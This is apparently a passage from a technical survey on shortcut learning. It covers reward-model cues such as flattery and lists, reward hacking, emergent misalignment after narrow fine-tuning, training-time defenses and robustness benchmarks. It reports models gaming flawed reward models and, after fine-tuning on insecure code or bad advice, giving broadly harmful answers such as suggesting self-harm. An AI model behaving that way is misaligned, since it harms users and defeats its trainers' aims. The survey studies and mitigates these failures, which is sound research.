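The team also tried to correct the reward models by fine-tuning them on edited data. In pairs where neither answer had a given cue, they added it to the rejected answer. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, mainly because it fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, and for lists from 12.6% to 17.3%. The answer with the added cue is always the worse one in the new pairs, so a reward model can learn to penalise the cue instead of ignoring it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this by pairing two answers with a question that neither of them addresses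 and labelling the pair a tie, which trains the reward model to give no credit for bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

### Making the reward independent of a cue

If a designer can measure the cue, the independence penalties developed for classifiers also work on reward models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance, which here means that changing only an answer's length or flattery would not change its reward. They sort answers into bins by the cue and add the penalty

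λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′),

summed over pairs of bins. The unconditional version applies this to all answers together, and the conditional version applies it to preferred and rejected answers separately.

In one experiment, researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of the correct, preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and of the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained Llama-3 8B with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this share to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%.

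The conditional penalty suits these data because the phrase depended on whether the answer was correct, just as the background in Waterbirds depended on the type of bird. However, the measure is lenient, because a prompt would not count even if 49 of its 50 answers contained the phrase.

Results on other cues were mixed. In sentiment tasks, Wang and colleagues made every positive training review mention a particular concept, such as food, and then measured accuracy on test reviews that mentioned it. On Yelp reviews, both penalties raised average accuracy from 70% to about 98%. On IMDB film reviews, the unconditional penalty raised it from 74% to 88%, but the conditional one lowered it to 58%. The unconditional penalty was also better at reducing the influence of gender, race and age on the model's decisions, with an average discrimination score of 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional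 penalty and 0.121 for the ordinary reward model. They leave the reasons for this trade-off to future work.

### Cues that nobody has named

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a method that does not require the designer to know in advance which cue a reward model will pick up. It splits the representation of an answer into two lists of numbers, one "causal" and one "non-causal", and computes the reward only from the causal list. An adversary is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal list, while gradient reversal trains the encoder to prevent this. Further terms limit the information in each list and require the two together to preserve the original representation.

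The adversary alone cannot keep a shortcut out of the reward. If a phrase predicts people's choices in the training data, it helps the adversary, so gradient reversal pushes it out of the non-causal list, and it can then end up in the causal list. Only the limit on how much information the causal list holds works against this.

Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected answers in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM limits information but does not split the representation, so the limit on information may explain much of CausalRM's improvement over the ordinary model.

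The team also used the reward models to train a language model to solve mathematics problems. Before this training, it solved 66.9% of them.

| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy on answer pairs | Language model's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points less accurate than the ordinary reward model on answer pairs, but the language model trained with InfoRM became far worse at mathematics. This is reward hacking, where a model earns high rewards without giving better answers. Reinforcement learning favours whatever answers the reward model overrates, and a fixed test set may contain few of them. Accuracy on answer pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train against.

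Another approach uses data from the setting where the reward model will be used. In a task from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a model must pick the odd one out of five foods, four of which belong to the same category. If that category is always fruit in training, the reward model can learn to reward anything that is not a fruit. An ordinary reward model often did no better than guessing on new categories. A domain-invariant one, which also received unlabelled examples from the new category, learned the correct rule.

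### How narrow fine-tuning spreads

Fine-tuning can also teach a much broader behaviour than the examples contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write code with hidden security flaws. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by suggesting self-harm. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

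Emergent misalignment resembles shortcut learning in that two behaviours fit the training data. A model trained on bad legal advice could learn to give harmful answers only about law or about everything. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the general behaviour requires smaller weight changes and is a more stable solution.

How far the harm spreads depends on the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test prompts were from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful as this distance increased, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without altering the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by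 52.5% on average.

Repairing a model after fine-tuning is difficult. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Shifting its internal activity towards honesty lowered this only to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. Such corrections can also make misalignment worse. When Li and colleagues took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model gave more misaligned answers.

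Further fine-tuning on good examples can look more effective than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), by Rao, Gong and colleagues, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to correct a misaligned model, which then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

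Changing only the course of training does not seem to help either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that fit the narrow data equally well and were better aligned in general. That leaves changing the loss, the model's activity during training, or the data.

### Preventing the spread during training

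Kaczér and colleagues compared such changes on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, and then asked it general questions. A language model judged each answer. The interventions were as follows:

- **KL penalty.** The loss is L(θ) + λ · KL(θ, θ₀), where L is the ordinary loss on the fine-tuning data and θ₀ is the original model. The penalty compares the two models' predictions on the fine-tuning data, with λ = 0.1.
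- **Feature-distance penalty (LDIFS).** The loss is L(θ) + λ · ‖a(θ) − a(θ₀)‖², where a is the internal activity at every fifth layer and λ = 1.
- **Preventive steering.** The team computes an "evil" direction e, the model's average activity when its instructions tell it to be evil minus its average activity when they tell it to be helpful. During training they replace the activity h at one layer with h + αe, where α = 5. After training they stop adding it.
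- **Inoculation prompting.** During training, the instructions tell the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant. Users of the trained model do not see or send this instruction.
- **Extra data.** The team mixes in ordinary, harmless examples amounting to 5% of the fine-tuning data.

Preventive steering adds the harmful shift during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to learn it. If fitting the bad advice requires the activity to move by 5 along the evil direction, and steering already adds 5, training does not push the weights to change in that direction. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests it on cheating in programming tasks, on flattery, and on restaurant reviews where mentions of ambience were a shortcut for predicting positive sentiment. In the reviews task, telling the model about the correlation worked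 better than telling it what answer to give.

The extra data can be a random sample or a selected one. To select it, the team gives each example the score

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on that example, L_aligned is the original model's loss, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. A high score means that the example fits an aligned model much better than a misaligned one. The team also drops answers that refuse a request, because these made the trained model less coherent. None of the misaligned models used for scoring learned from the dataset under test.

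The table gives results for the legal data. A good method should lower the first two columns and leave the third close to 22.73%, because a penalty that stops the model from learning would lower all three.

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.29% | 22.67% | 22.73% |
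| KL penalty | 2.21% | 2.25% | 8.73% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 26.75% | 19.92% | 22.03% |
| Preventive steering | 1.00% | 5.67% | 3.93% |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.46% | 13.63% | 18.07% |
| Random extra data | 2.33% | 19.97% | 21.20% |
| Selected extra data | 0.79% | 15.02% | 21.73% |

The KL penalty and steering prevented the general harm partly by preventing the model from learning the legal task. Selected extra data prevented almost all of the general harm and still let the model learn the task. Steering did the same on the code data, where it lowered misaligned answers to general questions from 4.01% to 0.08% while misaligned answers to coding questions stayed at about 51%. The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any λ from 0.01 to 1, so these strengths may have been too low.

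Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little. In a separate table with the same data and λ, the KL penalty scored 2.96% instead of 2.21%, a larger difference than the gap between steering and selected extra data.

In a larger model with 32 billion weights, 5% of selected data was less effective. It reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 35.42% to 7.89% on the medical data and from 40.83% to 4.01% on the legal data. Random extra data did slightly better on the legal data, at 3.21%. When selected data amounted to 50% of the fine-tuning set, the rate was below 0.5% on both datasets.

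### Side effects on harmless tasks

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models also needs harmless training to work. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings. When + and × swap roles, for example, 4 + 2 is 8. On three versions of this task, the model scored 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0% or 1% with the KL penalty, the same as before training. The other interventions did not prevent learning.

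A KL penalty discourages large changes in the model's predictions, and learning redefined arithmetic requires a large change. But the formula alone does not explain such a complete failure. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million. If λ is 0.1 and the code averages both terms over tokens in the same way, the loss is lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of about 70% or 90%, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. The failure may be due to the short training or to how the code scales the two terms.

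The KL penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language that rarely appears in fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Preventive steering did best, averaging 48.9% over five runs, compared with 40.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Steering failed in reinforcement learning. The team trained a smaller model on school mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over three runs:

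| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7% |
| With preventive steering, α = 1 | 66.0% |
| With preventive steering, α = 5 | 38.3% |
| With a KL penalty | 87.7% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| With 5% random extra data | 91.3% |

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes while the steering is active, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it learns from answers somebody else wrote. This difference probably explains the damage, because a strongly steered model may produce few correct answers to learn from.

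From all their tests, Kaczér and colleagues conclude that adding selected data is currently the best option. It adds little overhead once the examples have scores, but scoring them requires both an aligned model and several misaligned ones.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Bhalla and colleagues look for unwanted cues before training starts. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features out of many, which people can often interpret. Their procedure has four steps:

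1. Run the autoencoder on the prompts and on both answers in every preference pair.
2. Group features that tend to be active together into concepts.
3. Find the concepts that are more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse.
4. Show the strongest differences to a person, with examples, who decides which ones the model should not learn.

To check the predictions, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The differences in the data predicted how the model's answers changed, with an R² of 0.9 for concepts measured across the dataset. R² was lower, at 0.58, for concepts tied to one kind of prompt, partly because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci itself, so it does not show how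 well the method predicts behaviour on other kinds of prompt.

The search also showed that Dolci rewarded some answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO.

To stop the model from learning a concept u, the designer can subtract a score for it from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s_u(x, y).

In the example with lists, let the score be 1 for a list and 0 for any other answer. With λ = 0.5, the unearned bonus disappears, and lists stay at 10% of answers for any β. Unlike a stronger KL penalty, this correction leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, but it requires a score that depends only on whether the answer is a list. If tables scored 0.6, they would lose 0.3 of reward, and at β = 0.1 their odds would fall to a twentieth of what they should be.

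The results were similar when the team targeted one type of formatting at a time (bold text, dashes, emojis, horizontal lines or tables). Subtracting a score from the reward, or leaving the relevant tokens out of training, brought formatting close to its level before DPO with little loss of general ability. But every method also reduced other types of formatting. Scores from the sparse autoencoder caused fewer of these side effects than scores from other detectors, but they also reduced formatting less overall.

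Subtracting a score gave the most consistent improvement on refusals across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, while inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering towards refusal during training weakened the refusal direction, so steering the trained model along it had less effect than before. More generally, training against an internal detector can make that detector less reliable.

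Flattery was harder to change. The model already flattered users before DPO, and Dolci contained few clear examples that would change this. Subtracting a flattery score returned flattery to roughly its level before DPO, and larger values of λ reduced the model's general ability without reducing flattery further. Interventions also targeted four narrower behaviours, including flattery in answers about physics and invented links to sensitive resources. The best intervention reduced these behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

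## What comparisons and deployments show about reliability

Papers that propose a penalty usually show that it beats ordinary training. Three simpler remedies also beat ordinary training: balancing the groups in the training data, training on the worst-off group, and refitting only the final layer on balanced data. A penalty is worth the added complexity only if it beats these remedies too.

### Balanced sampling

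If a network relies on the background because mismatched birds are rare, a designer can increase their share of the training examples. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of doing this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from the rare groups more often. The table gives worst-group accuracy after a search over 50 random settings per method. CivilComments contains online forum comments that the model must label as toxic or not, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

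| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Subsampled groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO leads overall only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. An epoch of subsampling also took 5 minutes instead of 39.

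Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% in the original experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. Both teams used a pretrained ResNet-50, but Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When a new penalty beats a published figure for ordinary training, much of the gain may therefore come from tuning.

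Subsampling works surprisingly well, given that it leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger networks do better in the worst group with subsampling but worse with reweighting. On CelebA, a large network trained on subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, while a small one trained with reweighting had 25.6%, with about the same average error. A likely reason is that a large network can memorise the rare examples, however often they appear, and keep using the shortcut for the rest. In a subsampled dataset, the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

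### Group DRO needs a regulariser

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and minimises the weighted sum of the losses. If a network fits every training example, no group has a high loss, so the method has no group to prioritise. On CelebA with the usual weight penalty, Sagawa and colleagues got the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%, from group DRO as from ordinary training. Group DRO reached 86.7% with the penalty strength λ raised from 0.0001 to 0.1, and 88.3% with early stopping. For BERT on MultiNLI, a stronger weight penalty did not help, but early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

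Models still generalise less well on small groups. In the regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. For groups of 56 and 3,498 images, the added term is about eight times larger for the smaller group.

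Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but it assumes the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, built tests in which the examples in the smallest group differ between training and test data. They report that existing robust methods consistently failed on these tests. Their version also guards against shifts within each group, and allows larger shifts for smaller groups.

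### Refitting the final layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* calls its method deep feature reweighting (DFR). It trains a network in the ordinary way, discards the final layer, and fits a new one on held-out data with equally large groups. An L1 penalty keeps the new layer from using irrelevant features. The paper reports these worst-group accuracies:

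| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

DFR nearly matches group DRO while using group labels only for the validation data, because the network already represents the core feature. One network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% in its worst group, but 94.0% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on birds without backgrounds scored 95.5%. The paper also cites later work by Izmailov and colleagues, who found that features from ordinary training were about as useful as those from specialised methods such as group DRO. On these benchmarks, a penalty that reshapes the whole representation can therefore improve little on DFR's refit, which takes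 minutes.

DFR fails when the representation lacks the core feature, as in the cat-and-dog networks that Alavi trained from scratch. The DFR paper found such a case using images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. A new final layer could recognise the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the digits when the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it always matched.

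Refitting only the final layer can also be too weak to overcome a strong preference. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture rather than shape. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. On medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, conclude that DFR can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

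A penalty and a refit can also work together. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the training examples into two environments according to how clearly the network's representation separates each one from the wrong class. It trains the network with an invariance penalty across these environments, saves several versions, refits the final layer of each on balanced validation data, and keeps the best. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best other method with the same access to group labels. The comparison uses published scores from differently tuned experiments, so the three-point gain may not be due to the penalty alone.

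### DomainBed and new environments

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the standard comparison for environment penalties, which is built from seven image datasets. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. DomainBed trains a network on all environments but one and tests it on the one left out. It tries 20 random settings for each method and repeats the whole search three times. Comparing the first nine methods required training 45,900 networks.

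Careful tuning removed most of the apparent progress. Ordinary training reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best published method, and 67.5% on Office-Home, compared with 65.5%. Part of this advantage came from a larger network and from randomly cropping and recolouring the training images. But ordinary training also performed about as well as the other methods when they all used the same network and hyperparameter search.

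More recent results follow the same pattern. The table's figures for VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, come from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Its PACS figures come from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

| Training | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 81.1% |
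| MMD | 77.5% | 81.4% |
| CORAL | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Fishr | Not given | 85.5% |

IRM scores one point higher than ordinary training on one dataset and almost three points lower on the other. Fishr scores 1.7 points higher than ordinary training on PACS, but that is less than the 1.9-point difference between the two scores for ordinary training itself, 83.8% here and 85.7% in the original study.

These datasets may also be the wrong test for a penalty against shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in Colored MNIST, the environments change how the images look but probably not how their content relates to the label. If so, an invariance penalty has no unstable shortcut to remove.

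Gains can also disappear when the whole network is fine-tuned. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) proposes a causal method that improved average accuracy by about two to four points on three DomainBed datasets with most of the network frozen. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the method scored 95.0% on the photographs in PACS, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM. Photographs are the easiest part of PACS, so there was little room for any method to do better than the others.

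The pattern extends beyond images. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine signals such as video, sound and text. They describe the gains of specialised methods over ordinary training as marginal, but the gains varied a lot:

- In recognising actions in unfamiliar kitchens from video and sound, the best method reached 64.9% and ordinary training 59.8%.
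- In diagnosing motor faults, another method reached 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. The method that had won in the kitchens came last.
- In judging sentiment, the best method led by one point.

JAT uses gradient reversal to hide the environment from the classifier, which makes it the method in this comparison closest to the penalties described earlier. It improved results by 3.2 points on the kitchen data, 1.0 on the motor data and 0.5 on the sentiment data.

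### WILDS and four kinds of shift

WILDS (Koh and colleagues, 2021) covers both new environments and changes in the size of groups. According to *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the first WILDS comparison included only four methods on five datasets. On CivilComments, which is part of WILDS, balanced sampling, group DRO and DFR all score between 70% and 72% in the tables above. These scores are close enough that a designer can reasonably choose the method that needs the fewest resources.

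*Change is Hard* widened the comparison to 20 methods, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 models. It separates four problems that often occur together:

- A shortcut predicts the label in training but not in use.
- Some attributes are rare, such as comments that mention a small religion.
- Some classes are rare, such as blond hair in CelebA.
- Some attributes never appear in training, such as birds photographed in a desert.

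The methods tested, including IRM, CORAL and MMD, improved results for only some kinds of distribution shift. A penalty that works on the Waterbirds benchmark may therefore not help at a hospital where the only change is that new patients have different characteristics from earlier ones.

Yang and colleagues also found that higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are right. For example, CelebA's training data contain 1,387 blond men and 66,874 men with other hair colours. Suppose one model recognises 41% of the blond men and wrongly labels 1% of the others blond. About 46% of the men it labels blond are blond. A second model recognises 88% of the blond men but wrongly labels 10% of the others, so its precision is about 15%. The second model has much higher worst-group accuracy, but its "blond" predictions are far less reliable for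 a user who acts on them.

### Five corrections with very little data

Most benchmarks give each method hundreds of examples that contradict the shortcut. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison with far fewer. They used five image datasets:

- **Squares:** the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** the task is to recognise smiling celebrities, and the shortcut is how opaque a watermark is.
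- **Blond:** the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the task is to find breast cancer in tissue images, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the shortcut is their size.

The first four datasets each have 1,000 images, split between training and validation, and come in two versions. In the two-sided version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of images in each class, which leaves two minority groups. In the one-sided version, only one class is skewed. Each minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles has about 1,500 images and keeps its natural imbalance.

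For each version, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 normally, then tried to correct it with five methods: DFR, group DRO, the explanation penalty RR-ClArC, P-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the network's activations instead of penalising sensitivity to it. CFKD changes the training data, using an image generator to edit each picture until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher confirms that the true class is still the same, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label.

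The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, when the methods received the true group labels. CFKD does not use them.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, one-sided | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
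| Smiling, one-sided | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Blond, two-sided | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Blond, one-sided | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, two-sided | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Average | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 35.8 |

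RR-ClArC, the only one of the five methods built around an explanation penalty, came close to CFKD on this measure. Delzer and Bender treat average accuracy across groups as the main result, and CFKD scored highest on it in six of the nine cases.

The set-up put DFR and group DRO at a disadvantage. DFR is meant to use held-out images, but here it refitted the final layer on training images, usually 32. The network had already memorised most of these, so the loss was near zero and the layer hardly changed. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified 18% of them. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to correct one that already fitted its training data.

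CFKD had an advantage because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. Delzer and Bender intend this network to stand in for a human expert, who might judge less consistently. Bender also helped to invent CFKD and co-wrote a later paper on it with Delzer. The ranking is uncertain because the comparison used only one starting network per version and gave no error bars.

Delzer and Bender repeated the test with shortcut labels estimated by the clustering tool SpRAy. The labels were usable in only five of the nine cases, and even those depended mostly on a person sorting the clusters by hand.

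| Dataset | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, estimated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 1.8% | 53.6% | 75.2% |
| Squares, one-sided | 12.0% | 81.0% | 73.8% |
| Smiling, two-sided | 7.3% | 32.6% | 12.6% |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 42.1% | 54.9% | 34.7% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 45.8% |

On the last two datasets, correction with estimated labels performed worse on the worst group than no correction. On two-sided Squares, however, it performed 21.6 points better than correction with the true labels. The estimated labels there were almost all correct, so labelling errors cannot explain the difference, which arose when Delzer and Bender chose among the trained models.

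### Choosing λ with misleading validation data

If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, choosing λ by validation accuracy favours models that use it. Suppose 95% of validation images have a matching background, and compare two models:

| Model | Matching images | Mismatched images | Validation accuracy | Accuracy if half the images match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 99% | 60% | 97.1% | 79.5% |
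| λ = 10 | 94% | 94% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

A designer who chooses models by average validation accuracy can discard a penalty that has worked. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, choosing models by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowered every method's worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points. Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. Ordinary training reached 73.5% when the model was chosen by worst-group accuracy, so group labels helped more in choosing a model than in training one.

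Choosing a method's settings can go wrong even with separate training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a procedure that holds out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the held-out ones. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so this procedure would pick a model that relies on colour and fails in the test environment. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because any such rule assumes something about how the new data will differ.

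Group labels help only if the validation data contain enough mismatched examples. Delzer and Bender had two per minority group, so a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that classifies 30% of a group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both examples right. If a search tries 50 such models and their errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. RR-ClArC is especially prone to such lucky scores because it has many settings, including a λ that Delzer and Bender searched from 0.1 to 10 million. On two-sided Smiling with estimated labels, one of the 20 models with the highest validation scores was about as accurate as the best model found with true labels, but the search chose a worse one. Group DRO, with little to tune besides its weight penalty, gave steadier results.

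*Change is Hard* found that choosing models by their worst-class accuracy works surprisingly well without group labels. This method can still miss a shortcut if the shortcut predicts the correct label for 95% of the validation images in every class. *ProME* recommends comparing models after refitting the final layer, because a network with poor worst-group accuracy before the refit may contain better features than one that scores well.

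### Evidence from hospitals and products

Benchmarks use fixed test sets that researchers have often arranged to expose one shortcut. External validation is closer to real use because it tests a finished model at a site that supplied none of its training data. A prospective study is closer still because it applies the model to new cases as they arrive. A production report compares errors before and after a change to a working product.

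None of the medical studies compared above applied a penalised model to new patients or measured whether it changed a diagnosis. Camelyon17 has images from several hospitals, but Delzer and Bender used the same two for training and testing. Their scores therefore measure how far each correction reduced reliance on the colour cast, not how the model would perform at a third hospital with different equipment. The Follicles test set has only about 150 images, which is why four of the five methods could tie at exactly 66.7%. Le and colleagues tested DFR on realistic medical data, but their improved score in a known group is also a benchmark result.

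The closest evidence comes from fairness penalties. The fairness of chest X-ray models often did not carry over to other hospitals, while Google reported more equal error rates in its own products. Neither result shows whether penalties against relying on backgrounds, watermarks or scanner marks keep working after deployment.

A hospital that wants to use a penalised model therefore needs to run its own test, with enough cases that contradict the suspected shortcut. If the model is correct on 80% of these cases, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with a sample of 25 and about 5 with a sample of 250.
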